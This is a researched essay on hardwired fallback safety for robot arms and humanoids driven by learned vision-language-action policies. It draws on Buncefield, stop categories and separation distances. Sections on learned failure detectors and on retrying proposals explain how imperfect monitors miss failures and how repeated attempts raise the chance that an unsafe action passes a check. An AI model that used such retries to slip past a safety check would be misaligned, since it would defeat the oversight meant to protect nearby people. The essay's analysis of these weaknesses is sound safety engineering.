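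An ordinary camera cannot distinguish a hot cup from a cold one that looks the same. In *Safe-Night VLA* (2026), researchers gave a robot two identical bottles of water, one at about 60°C and the other at about 20°C. The bottles looked the same to an ordinary camera, but a thermal camera showed the hot one clearly. *Thermo-VLA* (2026) reports tests of a policy with thermal sensing on a real two-armed humanoid, in six tasks that included ranking objects by temperature. *ThermoAct* (2026) found that a thermal camera clearly helped with tasks such as picking up a warm cup, though it did not improve performance on every task. These systems use thermal images to improve the policy, but a fallback would also benefit more from a sensor that responds to the hazard than from more sophisticated logic.

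The fallback also needs much less information than the policy. Al-Eryani notes that a monitor only has to determine which side of the safety boundary the system is on, not its complete state. With three measurements that an attacker could not influence, the monitor in his model network could tolerate six corrupted channels instead of two. A robot may likewise benefit more from a few well-placed sensors outside the policy's control than from many that its computer can alter.

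### Two ways round the limit

Wan and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out safe operation with poor sensors. The designer can make the dangerous situation impossible in advance, or allow only actions that are safe in both situations.

For the first approach, the designer could limit the arm's speed and force so that no command can slosh the coffee out. In the 8-centimetre cup, a steady acceleration of about 2.5 metres per second squared brings the liquid up to the rim, and a sudden start can roughly double the rise. Motors and brakes that cannot exceed 1 metre per second squared would leave some margin. To prevent tilting, the designer could build the arm with parallel rods, like those in some desk lamps, that keep the gripper level in every position, but the arm would then be unable to pour. Alternatively, a thermostat in the kettle could keep the coffee below scalding temperature,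 which would remove the need to detect a dangerously hot cup.

Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* lists such limits for a commercial arm, covering joint position, speed, force, momentum and power. The tolerance is 50 millimetres per second for the speed of the hand and 25 newtons for its force. A quarter of a litre of coffee weighs about 2.5 newtons, a tenth of that force tolerance, so the force limit is too coarse to show whether a cup is full, and it can't show whether the coffee is hot. The safety system doesn't need this information, because it applies the same limit to every cup. Some of these functions, including the limits on joint position, depend on software.

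The second approach is to treat every cup as if it held scalding coffee. The fallback would permit only slow, level movements and would require the arm to put the cup on the counter, not into the person's hand. At 0.25 metres per second, the arm takes 3.2 seconds to carry a cup 80 centimetres, instead of 0.8 seconds at 1 metre per second. The delay hardly matters for one cup, but a robot in a busy café would serve far fewer customers.

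Sometimes two situations produce the same sensor reading, and no action is safe in both. A force sensor in the gripper might give the same reading for the handle of a cup and for a person's finger. Opening the gripper would drop hot coffee if it is holding the cup, but keeping it closed would crush the finger if it is holding one. In such cases Wan and colleagues hand control to a fallback that engineers have already shown to be safe. But if the fallback has only that force reading, it has no better basis than the learned controller for deciding whether to open the gripper.

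### Buncefield

A separate sensor can miss even a hazard that is easy to sense. On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. *Buncefield* (COMAH Competent Authority, 2011), the regulators' account, describes two defences against an overflow. A gauge displayed the level in the control room and could set off alarms at three heights. An independent switch above those heights was meant to shut the pipeline's valves automatically.

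At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck, showing a constant level while the tank kept filling, so none of the alarms sounded, and the supervisors were used to waiting for them. The independent switch did not act either. Petrol began to spill from the roof vents at 5:37 and formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across. By 6:01 more than 250,000 litres had escaped. Someone then pressed the fire alarm, which also started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured over 40 people, but the industrial estate next door was quiet early on a Sunday, and nobody died. The fire lasted five days.

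On the screen, a stuck gauge on a filling tank looked the same as a working gauge on an idle one. With that display alone, $\delta$ was zero. A pipeline flow reading would have distinguished the two cases, but the supervisors did not have one for this pipeline. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm if the level and the delivery data disagreed.

The independent switch worked separately from the gauge. If the deck floating on the petrol rose far enough, it would lift a hanging weight, which would move a magnet up to a set of contacts. A technician tested the contacts by raising a lever that lifted the magnet. Lowering the lever disabled the switch, and only a padlock kept the lever in its horizontal working position. The installers seem to have thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering, and they did not fit it. The lever could therefore be left down or fall by itself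 after a test, so checking the switch for hidden faults could leave it disabled.

A different arrangement of the contacts would have exposed the mistake. The manufacturer intended alarm switches to have a magnet that held the contacts closed at normal levels, so that moving the lever either way would set off the alarm. This is the same principle as de-energise to trip. The switch on Tank 912 worked the opposite way. Its magnet had to reach the contacts before the switch responded, so nothing indicated that the lever had fallen. The switch also acted on the valves through a programmable controller, so the protection was not hardwired from end to end.

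The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they did not always record the fault. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the site depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, but the switch was often inoperable, which made the site depend more on the gauge. One supervisor asked for a second switch because he no longer trusted the gauge.

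### What a separate sensor requires

After the Buncefield fire, the Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) called for overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the gauge and acts automatically. The Board wanted automatic action because two alarms that rely on the same supervisor can both fail if that supervisor is distracted. On a kitchen robot arm, the limit switch should likewise stop the motors without waiting for anyone to respond to a warning.

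The Board also had doubts about simple switches, which weaken the case for hardwired logic on grounds of simplicity. A simple switch can fail without any sign, and the only complete test of one on a tank roof is to fill the tank to the danger level. The Board encouraged the industry to adopt sensors that check themselves, such as a tuning fork that vibrates continuously. Liquid changes the vibration, and a fork that stops vibrating altogether is broken.

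A robot arm has an advantage here because a technician can test most of its sensors by producing the conditions they detect. With nobody else nearby, the technician can move the elbow slowly until the limit switch opens, and pull on the hand with a spring balance until the clutch slips. Testing the speed switch requires running the arm too fast in an empty room. If the technician did a complete test every day, a switch with one dangerous fault per million hours would have a probability of failure on demand of 0.000012, compared with 0.0044 for a yearly test.

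The design should also make it impossible to leave the sensor disabled after a test. After Buncefield, the switch's manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal. Moving the arm's elbow is a better test than pressing the switch by hand, because it also reveals a loose bracket or a bent lever and needs no special test position.

The machine should not run while its sensor is out of service. Tank 911, another busy petrol tank at Buncefield, operated without a working high-level switch for at least nine months. If the arm's limit switch is part of a de-energise-to-trip circuit, removing it for repair stops the arm until someone fits a replacement or deliberately bridges the wires.

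## How learned policies fail, and learned detectors wired to a hardwired stop

The kitchen arm's switches trip at set limits of position, speed, force and tilt, so they help only when a failing policy pushes the arm past one of those limits. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show in detail how vision-language-action policies fail, but most recorded whether the robot finished its task, not how hard or fast it moved.

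### What goes wrong on real robots

*Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) reports 2,892 trials of five policies on a small tabletop arm, the SO-101. Every policy was trained on the same 1,200 demonstrations, and three were then tested on new combinations of familiar objects, words and movements. For example, the arm had to pick out an upside-down white cup after training in which "upside-down" had referred only to other objects. Success fell from around 70% on familiar combinations to between 41% and 52% on new ones. When the instruction named the object directly in matching scenes, the arm succeeded in 82% to 89% of trials, so the policies could usually make the right movement but often chose the wrong one.

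The three policies failed 489 of the 900 trials with new combinations. In 148 of these failures, the arm did nothing when it should have added or removed an object. In at least 149 more, it went for the wrong object, such as an open cup instead of a closed one.

Tien-Smith and colleagues also gave the arm instructions that nothing on the table satisfied. The arm should have stayed still, but did so in only 3 of 180 trials. In the kitchen, a person might ask for the cup with a lid when there is only an open one, and the arm would bring the open cup in a smooth, controlled motion.

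Missed grasps are common too. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) traced them mostly to position errors of less than a centimetre or a slightly wrong wrist angle. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found that VLAs still had unstable grasps and repetition loops, in which the arm keeps repeating the same unsuccessful movement.

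### Which failures would open a switch

| Failure | Likely effect on the kitchen arm's switches |
|---|---|
| Missed grasp | None if the gripper closes on air; the clutch may slip if the gripper presses on the counter |
| Freezing | None while the computer keeps sending commands on time |
| Repeated motion | None, if each attempt stays within the limits |
| Wrong object | None, because the motion is normal |
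| Correct motion with no valid target | None, for the same reason |
| Collision or blocked path | The clutch slips if the force is high enough |
| Jerky motion | The speed or tilt switch may open |

By this sorting, at least 297 of the 489 failures in Spa-Bench, or 61%, probably wouldn't have opened any switch. That figure doesn't apply to robots in general, because the researchers designed the tasks to expose mistakes about spatial language.

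The published data do not allow a firm answer for the last two rows. *ProgVLA* (2026) attributes 10 of 32 failed real-world trials to an object in the way, such as a pot between the arm and the cup it was reaching for, but reports no contact forces for these trials. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reports that the objects a robot hits are almost always ones it is not working with at the time. Its chart counts each kind of failure once per task, so brushing a chair once counts the same as striking it ten times.

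Jerky motion is also hard to judge from Spa-Bench. In preliminary runs, two of the policies shook the arm enough to spoil its grasps, so the researchers smoothed the commands before the scored trials. The results therefore leave out some of the motion that a speed switch might have caught. The nine failure categories also don't include collision, excessive force or excessive speed. Someone could calculate the arm's speed from the recorded joint positions, but not the force of a contact.

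### A detector that reads the policy's internal numbers

If most failures look normal to a switch, a second learned system might still recognise them. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, built one that reads the policy's own internal activity. Each time the policy computes a chunk of actions, its last layer produces a long list of numbers, $e_t$, just before the final conversion into commands. In one version of SAFE, a small network $g$ reduces this list to a single number, a function $\sigma$ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1, and the detector keeps a running total:

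$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big).$$

The network learns from past runs, each labeled only as a success or a failure. SAFE raises an alarm when $s_t$ crosses a limit that varies during the run. It sets this limit with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the scores of earlier successful runs. If new runs resemble those, the share of successful runs that ever trigger an alarm will not exceed a figure the designer chooses. The calculation adds less than a millisecond per chunk.

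The real-robot test used a Franka Panda arm running a policy called π0-FAST on 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a marker in a cup. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task. They held three tasks out of training and repeated the experiment with five different splits. They measured how often a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%. The best version of SAFE reached 87% on tasks from its training and 64% on new ones.

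The second figure matters more for a general-purpose robot, and it is low. The policy's own uncertainty was a worse guide still. The best of four uncertainty measures scored 54% on new tasks, so this policy must often have been confident when it failed.

On new tasks, SAFE also stopped more successful runs than the chosen limit on false alarms allowed. This happened in three of the five combinations of policy and test, including the one on the real arm. The limit is no longer guaranteed on new tasks because they produce different scores from the tasks used to set it.

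Warning time is hard to interpret. In simulation, SAFE often raised the alarm before a person watching the video would have taken over. With π0-FAST, it predicted 40% of the failures after the first step, when the arm had hardly moved. An alarm that early is probably a forecast that the task is too hard, since the policy has had no time to make a mistake. In the published examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

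### A detector that needs no failed runs

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that can be built without collecting failures. It runs two tests and raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold. The first measures how far the policy's last-layer values are from those it produces on its training data. The second compares successive chunks of actions where they overlap in time, because a failing policy often keeps changing its planned actions.

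The tests covered two policies, X-VLA and π0.5, on six real-world tasks with roughly 80 runs each. The thresholds were based on twenty successful runs per task, with a target of 5% false alarms. In the table, "caught" is the share of failed runs that raised an alarm, and "false" is the share of successful runs that did.

| Task | X-VLA caught | X-VLA false | π0.5 caught | π0.5 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
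| Blocks | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
| Cups | 96% | 8% | – | – |
| Kitchen | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
| Stack T | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

The entry for π0.5 on Cups is blank because the paper prints identical figures for both policies on that task. This repetition is probably a copying error, since the paper's other measures differ widely between the two. Some of the false-alarm rates are based on very few runs. The published accuracy figures imply that the 0% for X-VLA on Stack T comes from about one successful run, and the 17% on Mixer from about six.

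Comparing chunks is slow for a safety stop. To ignore harmless changes of plan, the detector gives each new reading a weight of 0.1 and the running average a weight of 0.9. If the disagreement jumped from zero to twice the threshold, the alarm would trigger at the seventh reading. With π0.5, each pass through the policy and detector took 78 milliseconds, so seven passes take at least 0.55 seconds. In that time, a hand moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 14 centimetres. The first test has no such averaging, so it can respond sooner.

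Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, which is how many of the Spa-Bench trials failed. They suggest adding a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that checks whether actions are consistent and uses such a model to assess video of the task. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make detectors that read internal numbers more robust when conditions change, and *FailureSpot* (2026) scores each moment of a run to find when the failure began.

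### Unsuccessful runs and dangerous ones

SAFE and VLA-FAIL define a failure as a run in which the robot did not complete its task. This definition counts a harmless freeze above an empty counter as a failure, but counts a run as a success if the arm swings scalding tea past someone's face before setting the cup down. SAFE would treat the tea run as a good example in training, so the detector could learn to accept it. The detection rates in the table therefore do not measure the share of dangerous failures caught, which neither paper reports separately.

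A detector can instead learn from labeled examples of danger. Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, trained a network on collisions and near approaches, and used it to correct or replace a policy's actions just before the robot carried them out. With a simulated Panda arm reaching past an obstacle, the share of runs with a collision fell from 70% to zero in 100 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. In a large simulated maze, the share fell only from 65% to 41%. Collecting such labels on a real robot beside a person would be much harder, because the training data have to include dangerous motion.

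### A contact that can open the circuit but not hold it closed

A detector this unreliable could not replace the switches, but it can safely work alongside them. Let $C$ be 1 when every contact in the hardwired chain is closed, $D$ be 1 while the detector reports no failure, and $P$ be the reset button. A relay $L$ and the motor power $M$ then follow

$$L_{\text{new}} = D\,(P + L_{\text{old}}), \qquad M = C\,L.$$

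$M$ is 0 whenever $C$ is 0, so the detector, like the computer's series contact, can add trips but cannot prevent the hardwired ones. Because $L$ holds itself in, even a momentary alarm stops the arm until someone presses reset. The designer can drive $D$ with pulses, as in the watchdog relay, so that a crashed detector also stops the arm.

The detector doesn't need to be isolated from the policy's computer when it is wired as an extra contact in series with the switches. SAFE has to read the policy's internal activations, so a fault in that computer can easily reach it. That would make it unsuitable as the only fallback, but a contact in series can't bypass the switches, even if the detector fails.

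The gain depends on which failures the detector catches that the switches miss. If the switches sense a share $s$ of demands and the detector catches a share $d$ of the rest, together they sense $s + (1-s)d$. With the earlier invented figure of $s = 0.5$ and $d = 0.4$, the total is 0.7, and the share of demands on which the fallback prevents harm rises from 0.45 to 0.63.

The value of $d$ may be much lower than a detector's overall success rate. Seligmann and colleagues found that their comparison of chunks worked well when the robot made rapid, jerky motions, which a speed switch might catch anyway. Both methods can miss mistakes when the robot moves slowly and smoothly and the policy is confident. The designer would have to measure $d$ on dangerous runs that open no switch, which the published tests don't do.

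Like the policy's computer, the detector must have no way to raise the speed limit or reset the stop. Leaving out a limit switch because the detector seems to cover the same hazard weakens the hardwired layer, much as AECL did when it left interlocks out of the Therac-25.

### The cost in false trips

If the robot makes 20 cups of tea a day, a detector that stops 5% of successful runs causes an average of one false trip a day. At 14%, the rate for π0.5 on Blocks, it causes nearly three. A counter that locks the arm after three trips in a day would lock it on more than half of days at the 14% rate and about one day in 13 at the 5% rate.

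Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, give a simple test of whether intervening pays. They attached a detector similar to SAFE to three policies in simulation and let it trigger a recovery movement. Let $S$ and $F$ be the shares of runs that succeed and fail without it. If the intervention rescues a share $c$ of the failures and spoils a share $b$ of the successes, the success rate changes by

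$$cF - bS.$$

This is a gain only if $b/c$ is smaller than $F/S$. In one set of tasks, π0.5 already succeeded 124 times for every failure, so spoiling 1% of the successful runs would have outweighed rescuing every failed one.

Dangerous runs are rarer still on the kitchen arm. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is dangerous, and the detector stops 80% of dangerous runs and 5% of safe ones. It then causes about 62 false trips for every dangerous run it stops. The designer might reasonably accept this, because preventing a serious burn is worth interrupting the tea-making 62 times. But the person pressing reset will find nothing wrong 62 times out of 63, and may stop checking.

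The detector should therefore have its own relay, with its own key-operated bypass. A technician tired of false trips can then bypass the detector alone and leave the hardwired protection in place.

### When the policy may try again

Some designs check each action before the robot carries it out. If the check rejects a proposal, the policy produces another. This weakens a statistical check, as Wan and colleagues show with a short calculation. Suppose the check wrongly passes 5% of unsafe proposals, its errors are independent, and every proposal is unsafe. The chance that at least one of $k$ proposals passes is

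$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k,$$

which is 0.40 after ten tries and 0.92 after fifty. A policy that needs 64 milliseconds per proposal, like GR00T N1, could make fifty in 3.2 seconds. It need not be trying to defeat the check, because varied proposals and permission to retry are enough.

The figures change if the errors are related. If a single fault, such as a dirty lens, makes the check misjudge every proposal, further tries leave the chance at 0.05. In the worst case the errors never coincide, so one of the first twenty proposals is certain to pass.

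A stricter check passes fewer unsafe actions but also rejects more safe ones. To keep the total chance of passing an unsafe proposal at 5% over fifty independent tries, the check can pass only about 0.1% of such proposals. Suppose its scores for safe and unsafe actions follow two bell curves whose averages are three standard deviations apart. If the check passes 5% of unsafe actions, it rejects 9% of safe ones. If it passes 0.1%, it rejects 53%.

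Another remedy is to wire the check to the stop circuit, so that the first rejection stops the arm and relay $L$ prevents a second try until someone presses reset. This works only if that person investigates first. Someone who pressed reset five times in a row, as many times as a Therac-25 operator could press "proceed", would allow six tries and raise the chance to 0.26.

Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. A task may take 40 passes through the policy. If the check on each pass had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 87% of tasks that were going well would end in a trip. The limit in SAFE avoids this because it applies to the whole run, however many checks it contains.

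Repeated lunges do not weaken a fixed physical limit in the same way. A working speed switch opens on every lunge, and if its contacts have welded, it lets them all through. For the relay with a yearly test, the chance that at least one of fifty lunges in quick succession gets through is therefore about 0.0044, the same as for a single lunge, rather than the 0.20 that fifty independent chances of failure would give. Real switches vary a little, opening perhaps at 0.24 metres per second one day and 0.26 the next, but the designer can allow for the highest value.

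With repeated attempts, a policy can still make a dangerous motion that no limit catches. If 5% of the policy's dangerous motions stay below every threshold, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one such motion in ten attempts is again 0.40. The stop circuit reduces this chance, because any attempt that crosses a threshold stops the arm and ends the series. It does not stop a policy that stays below the thresholds every time.

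The limits also apply to each movement separately, not to the combined effect of several. An arm stuck in a repetition loop could nudge a cup towards the edge of the worktop ten times without pushing hard enough to slip the clutch. A ratchet counter on one of the joints could stop the arm after ten similar swings, but it would also stop the arm during tasks like stirring the tea.

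## What the robot should do when the fallback takes over

A speed switch, a ratchet counter and a learned detector can all open the stop circuit, but this only helps if the robot then does something safe. The fifth premise is that such an action exists. In the formula $s(1-q)a$, this premise corresponds to $a$, the share of trips that remove the hazard. So far, the kitchen arm's only response has been to cut the motor power and let springs clamp the brakes.

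### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Category | What happens | What hardwired parts can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors stops at once | All of it |
| 1 | The motors brake under control, then lose power | Time the stop and cut the power at the end |
| 2 | The motors brake under control, then hold position with the power on | Cut the power if the robot moves again |

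An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because category 2 leaves the motors live.

Opening contactors in the motor supply gives a category 0 stop. Most modern drives can also do this with safe torque off, which disables the transistors that feed the motor windings. The drive stays powered, but the motor can't produce torque, even from energy left in the drive's capacitors. On many drives, removing the voltage from two input terminals triggers safe torque off, and a relay contact can do that without any software. Other drives receive the request as a network message, so the stop depends on a stored program again.

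Safe torque off removes the motor's torque but does not stop the arm. Without torque, a horizontal arm starts to fall, and if its weight is spread evenly, the hand accelerates at about 1.5 times gravity. If the brakes take 35 milliseconds to clamp, the hand can drop 0.9 centimetres and reach half a metre per second before they act. A timing relay can avoid the drop by applying the spring brakes first and removing the torque 50 milliseconds later, if the brakes are strong enough to overcome a motor that is still driving the joint. Many robot brakes are meant mainly to hold a joint that has already stopped, and they wear quickly if they have to stop a moving arm every day.

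A category 1 stop is gentler, but the drive's software does the braking. The relays can only start a timer and cut the power when it runs out. If the software fails to brake the arm, the policy can still drive the motors at full power until then. The earlier stopping distance of 10.6 centimetres assumed only 0.1 seconds of motor power after the trip. If the timer allows 0.3 seconds and the gearing limits the hand to 1 metre per second, the hand travels 34 centimetres. The designer can avoid most of the extra distance by adding a second speed switch, set at 0.35 metres per second, that bypasses the timer. If the arm speeds up when it should be slowing, this switch cuts the power early and the hand travels about 14 centimetres.

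Some braking needs no software. If contactors disconnect a permanent-magnet motor from its drive and connect the windings to resistors, the motor becomes a generator and resists its own motion. The braking torque fades as the motor slows, so the arm still needs a mechanical brake to hold it.

Relays mostly can't provide Category 2, because holding a joint still under a changing load takes continuous correction. A flapper-nozzle controller could hold one joint of an air-powered arm, since its output varies smoothly with the error. But the arm would need a controller for each joint, and the air supply would have to keep working.

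### How far away people have to be

Someone may be walking towards the arm while it stops. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of the standard ISO 13855, covers how far a light beam or floor mat must be from the danger. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the current formula as

$$S = K\,T + D_{DS} + Z.$$

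$K$ is the person's speed, taken as 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for a reaching hand. If the higher speed gives a distance of more than half a metre, the designer may use the lower one. $T$ is the total time from detection to standstill. $D_{DS}$ allows for a person reaching past the detector, which Controls, Drives & Automation lists as reaching over, through or under the protective field. $Z$ covers factors such as measurement error and fading brakes.

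If the machine keeps moving towards the person after the trip, the designer adds that distance as a further term, $S_M$. For a machine that starts at speed $v_0$, accelerates at $a$ during the control delay $t_s$ and then slows at $d$ for a time $t_m$, mechanics gives

$$S_M = v_0 T + \tfrac12 a\,t_s^2 + a\,t_s t_m - \tfrac12 d\,t_m^2.$$

Pilz's page omits the third term, which is the extra braking distance due to speed gained during the delay. For the kitchen arm, the full expression gives 10.6 centimetres and the shorter one gives 3.1. The error may be on the page and not in the standard, but a designer who copied the shorter expression would put the beam too close.

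The table compares a relay trip with two pneumatic ones. The component delays are illustrative. The air-line delays come from the earlier tube calculation, plus 20 milliseconds for the valve. The table uses 0.85 metres for $D_{DS}$, which is the 2010 edition's allowance for an arm reaching between widely spaced beams, and 5 centimetres for $Z$.

| | Relays | Air, 1-metre line | Air, 10-metre line |
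|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (s) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Relays, or air line and valve (s) | 0.045 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Brakes clamp (s) | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Arm slows to a stop (s) | 0.15 | 0.165 | 0.20 |
| **Total time $T$ (s)** | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.685 |
| Person walks, $1.6\,T$ (m) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Hand moves, $S_M$ (m) | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| $D_{DS} + Z$ (m) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
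| **Separation $S$ (m)** | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Air logic mounted on the robot is almost as good as relays, but air logic at the end of a long tube is much worse. Faster electronics would not help much. Replacing the relays with an instantaneous switch would only reduce the separation from 1.4 metres to 1.2, because most of that distance is the allowance for reach.

The formula assumes that people walk. A child running at 3 metres per second covers 75 centimetres in 0.25 seconds, 35 centimetres more than the table allows. ISO (2024) also excludes ejected fluids and "gravity falls" from the standard's scope, so the distance does not account for tea spilling from the cup or a humanoid toppling over.

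### When stopping does harm

The tea drinker has to sit well inside 1.4 metres for the arm to hand over the cup. For that person, the state the arm stops in matters more than how fast it stops.

Even an ordinary stop can spill the tea, because the brakes slow the hand at twice the rate that brings the liquid to the rim. Braking more gently, at 1 metre per second squared, would probably keep the tea in, but the arm would then need 0.75 seconds to stop from its worst-case speed, and the separation would rise to 2.6 metres, slightly more than with the long air line. Since one kind of stop can't both keep the tea in and keep the separation short, the designer could wire the relays to trigger two. The tilt switch could start a gentle category 1 stop, while the beam and the slip switch cut the power at once.

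A pinned hand is a harder case, and much depends on where the slipping clutch sits. If it is between the brake and the arm, a firm push makes the clutch slip, so the arm can move even with the brake locked. On the counterweighted arm, with the clutch set to 10 newton-metres, the trapped person could free the hand with a push of about 12.5 newtons, or a little more if the gripper is holding a full cup. If the clutch is on the motor side of the brake, the person could not push the arm away, and someone else would have to find the manual brake release.

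Some objects stay dangerous after the robot stops. An arm that stops with a kitchen knife at face height is a hazard to anyone who turns round, and a hot pan can still burn whatever it touches. In these cases the fallback has to act on the tool as well as the joints. A knife could have a spring-loaded sheath that an electromagnet holds back while the robot runs. When the fallback trips, it would cut power to the magnet and the spring would push the sheath over the blade, though no similar mechanism would cool a hot pan.

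Half-finished tasks raise the same difficulty more broadly. If the arm has just turned on a gas ring and not yet lit it, stopping leaves the gas flowing, so the trip must also close a valve. If a care robot is lifting someone out of bed, stopping leaves them in the air, so the machine needs a hand-operated valve or crank to lower them slowly. Relays can carry out any of these actions, but only if someone has anticipated them and wired them in. A general-purpose policy is attractive because it can take on tasks its makers did not list, but each new task may need a safe state that the circuit doesn't provide. So $a$ depends on what people ask the robot to do, which the circuit's designer cannot control.

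### Why a walking robot falls

The kitchen arm at least stays up when it loses power. A walking robot usually does not. Digit 5, a humanoid that the American company Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to a Chinese launch report, 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). If its centre of mass is about 0.9 metres up, a fall to the floor releases

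$$mgh = 129 \times 9.8 \times 0.9 \approx 1{,}140 \text{ joules}.$$

Safe torque off would let the robot's legs fold under it. Brakes would keep the joints rigid, so the robot would topple like a post. The top of a uniform post 1.8 metres tall hits the ground at 7.3 metres per second, and the falling post can hit anyone standing within 1.8 metres.

Brakes do work if the robot is standing still. A shop mannequin stays up without power because its centre of mass is above its feet, and a locked humanoid is a heavy mannequin. Let $x$ be the distance of the centre of mass in front of the middle of the foot, $v$ its forward speed, $h$ its height and $\ell$ the distance from the middle of the foot to the toe. To a good approximation, the locked robot stays up if

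$$x + v\sqrt{h/g} < \ell.$$

For $h = 0.9$ metres the square root is 0.30 seconds. With a foot 24 centimetres long, $\ell$ is 12 centimetres, so a robot whose weight is over the middle of its foot can move at no more than 0.4 metres per second when the brakes clamp if it is to stay upright. At a walking speed of 1 metre per second, the left-hand side is 30 centimetres and the robot falls over. The test has the same form as the weighted sum $x + \tau v$ that a pneumatic beam can compute, so hardwired logic could in principle detect when locking is safe. It would provide no alternative when locking is unsafe, which is most of each stride.

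The robot must then keep balancing or get down in a controlled way. Without correction, a lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.3 seconds. Three relays take 45 milliseconds to switch, and the lean grows by only 16% in that time. An on/off circuit might keep a single rod upright, with a constant wobble. The main obstacle is controlling a humanoid's legs, which typically have six joints each. The torque each joint needs varies continuously with the angles of the others, the load in the robot's hands and where the next foot can land, but a relay can supply only full torque, none, or full torque in reverse. At ten operations a second, a relay with a life of 300,000 operations would also wear out in a little over eight hours.

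### The humanoid that sits down

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that the company's third-generation Digit first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, and when communication with it failed, the robot fell. Stopping when a signal is lost is the standard fail-safe response for an arm with brakes, but it created a new hazard for a robot on legs.

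Agility Robotics responded by moving Digit's safety controller on board and adding a category 1 stop. The controller is a PLC, so its logic is a stored program. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that after someone presses the stop button, the actuators keep their power until the robot can come to rest without falling over. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, the devices involved exchange safety messages over a data network. These changes still did not allow people to work beside the robot, and Agility Robotics kept every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers.

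With Digit 5, the company is trying to remove the barriers. Pearl (2026), in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*, quotes its press release, which says the robot monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes the promotional video, in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Lowering the body is sensible engineering, though the headlines make it look like fear. A robot that lowers itself removes much of the energy of a possible fall before anything has gone wrong, and once down it can lose power without much harm.

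The published accounts allow a fairly clear division of the sequence.

| Step | What carries it out |
|---|---|
| Detect a person | AI algorithms and several kinds of sensor, with an NVIDIA computer on the robot |
| Choose a response | A separate safety controller, which the company calls software-based |
| Get down without falling | Balance control, with the motors powered |
| Cut the power once down | Could be hardwired; the accounts do not describe the circuit |

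The first row comes from Agility Robotics and its press release, and the second from 凤凰网 and Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The third is a safe inference, since no unpowered mechanism could make a walking robot kneel on request. Part of that step may be learned. NVIDIA reports that Agility Robotics trained Digit across billions of simulated steps to recover from shoves and uneven ground. If Digit 5 uses a similar controller, the action meant to make the robot safe depends on a trained component, which a fallback layer was supposed to avoid.

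Sitting down is also a response to a person rather than to a failing policy. If the policy that chooses tasks goes wrong while the balance controller still works, the safety controller can order the robot to sit, which is useful. If the balance controller itself fails, the robot can't sit. The company said the earlier PLC guarded against a software bug or a bad decision in the main control system, but that description doesn't specify how much of the balancing would still work after such a bug.

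There is no operating record yet either. 凤凰网 puts early access in the first half of 2027 and general sale at the end of that year. When NVIDIA described its part in the detection system, certification by an outside body was still to come. The standards for such robots are also unfinished. How long the robot takes to get down will matter a great deal. If it needs 1.5 seconds, a person walking towards it covers 2.4 metres in that time, so the system has to detect them from further away than that, and it may not do so around a blind corner.

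Hardwired logic still has a modest job here, which is to keep people out until the robot is down. Let $K$ be a switch in a stool or cradle that closes under the robot's weight, and $M$ the power to its motors. A lock on the gate that opens only when

$$L = K\,\bar M$$

lets nobody in while the robot is standing or powered. Relays can do this very well. But the gate has to stay, and getting rid of it was the commercial purpose of Digit 5.

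### Safe states that need no power

If relays cannot balance a robot, perhaps its body can be designed not to need them for balance. Springs, dampers, gears and vents all work without a program, and some need no signal either.

A spring is good for returning something to one known position. It can hold a gripper closed so that the cup doesn't fall in a power cut, or balance the weight of an arm so that the joints can go limp without the hand dropping. But it can't adapt to obstructions. A spring strong enough to pull the kitchen arm back from the person would pull just as hard if their sleeve had caught on the gripper.

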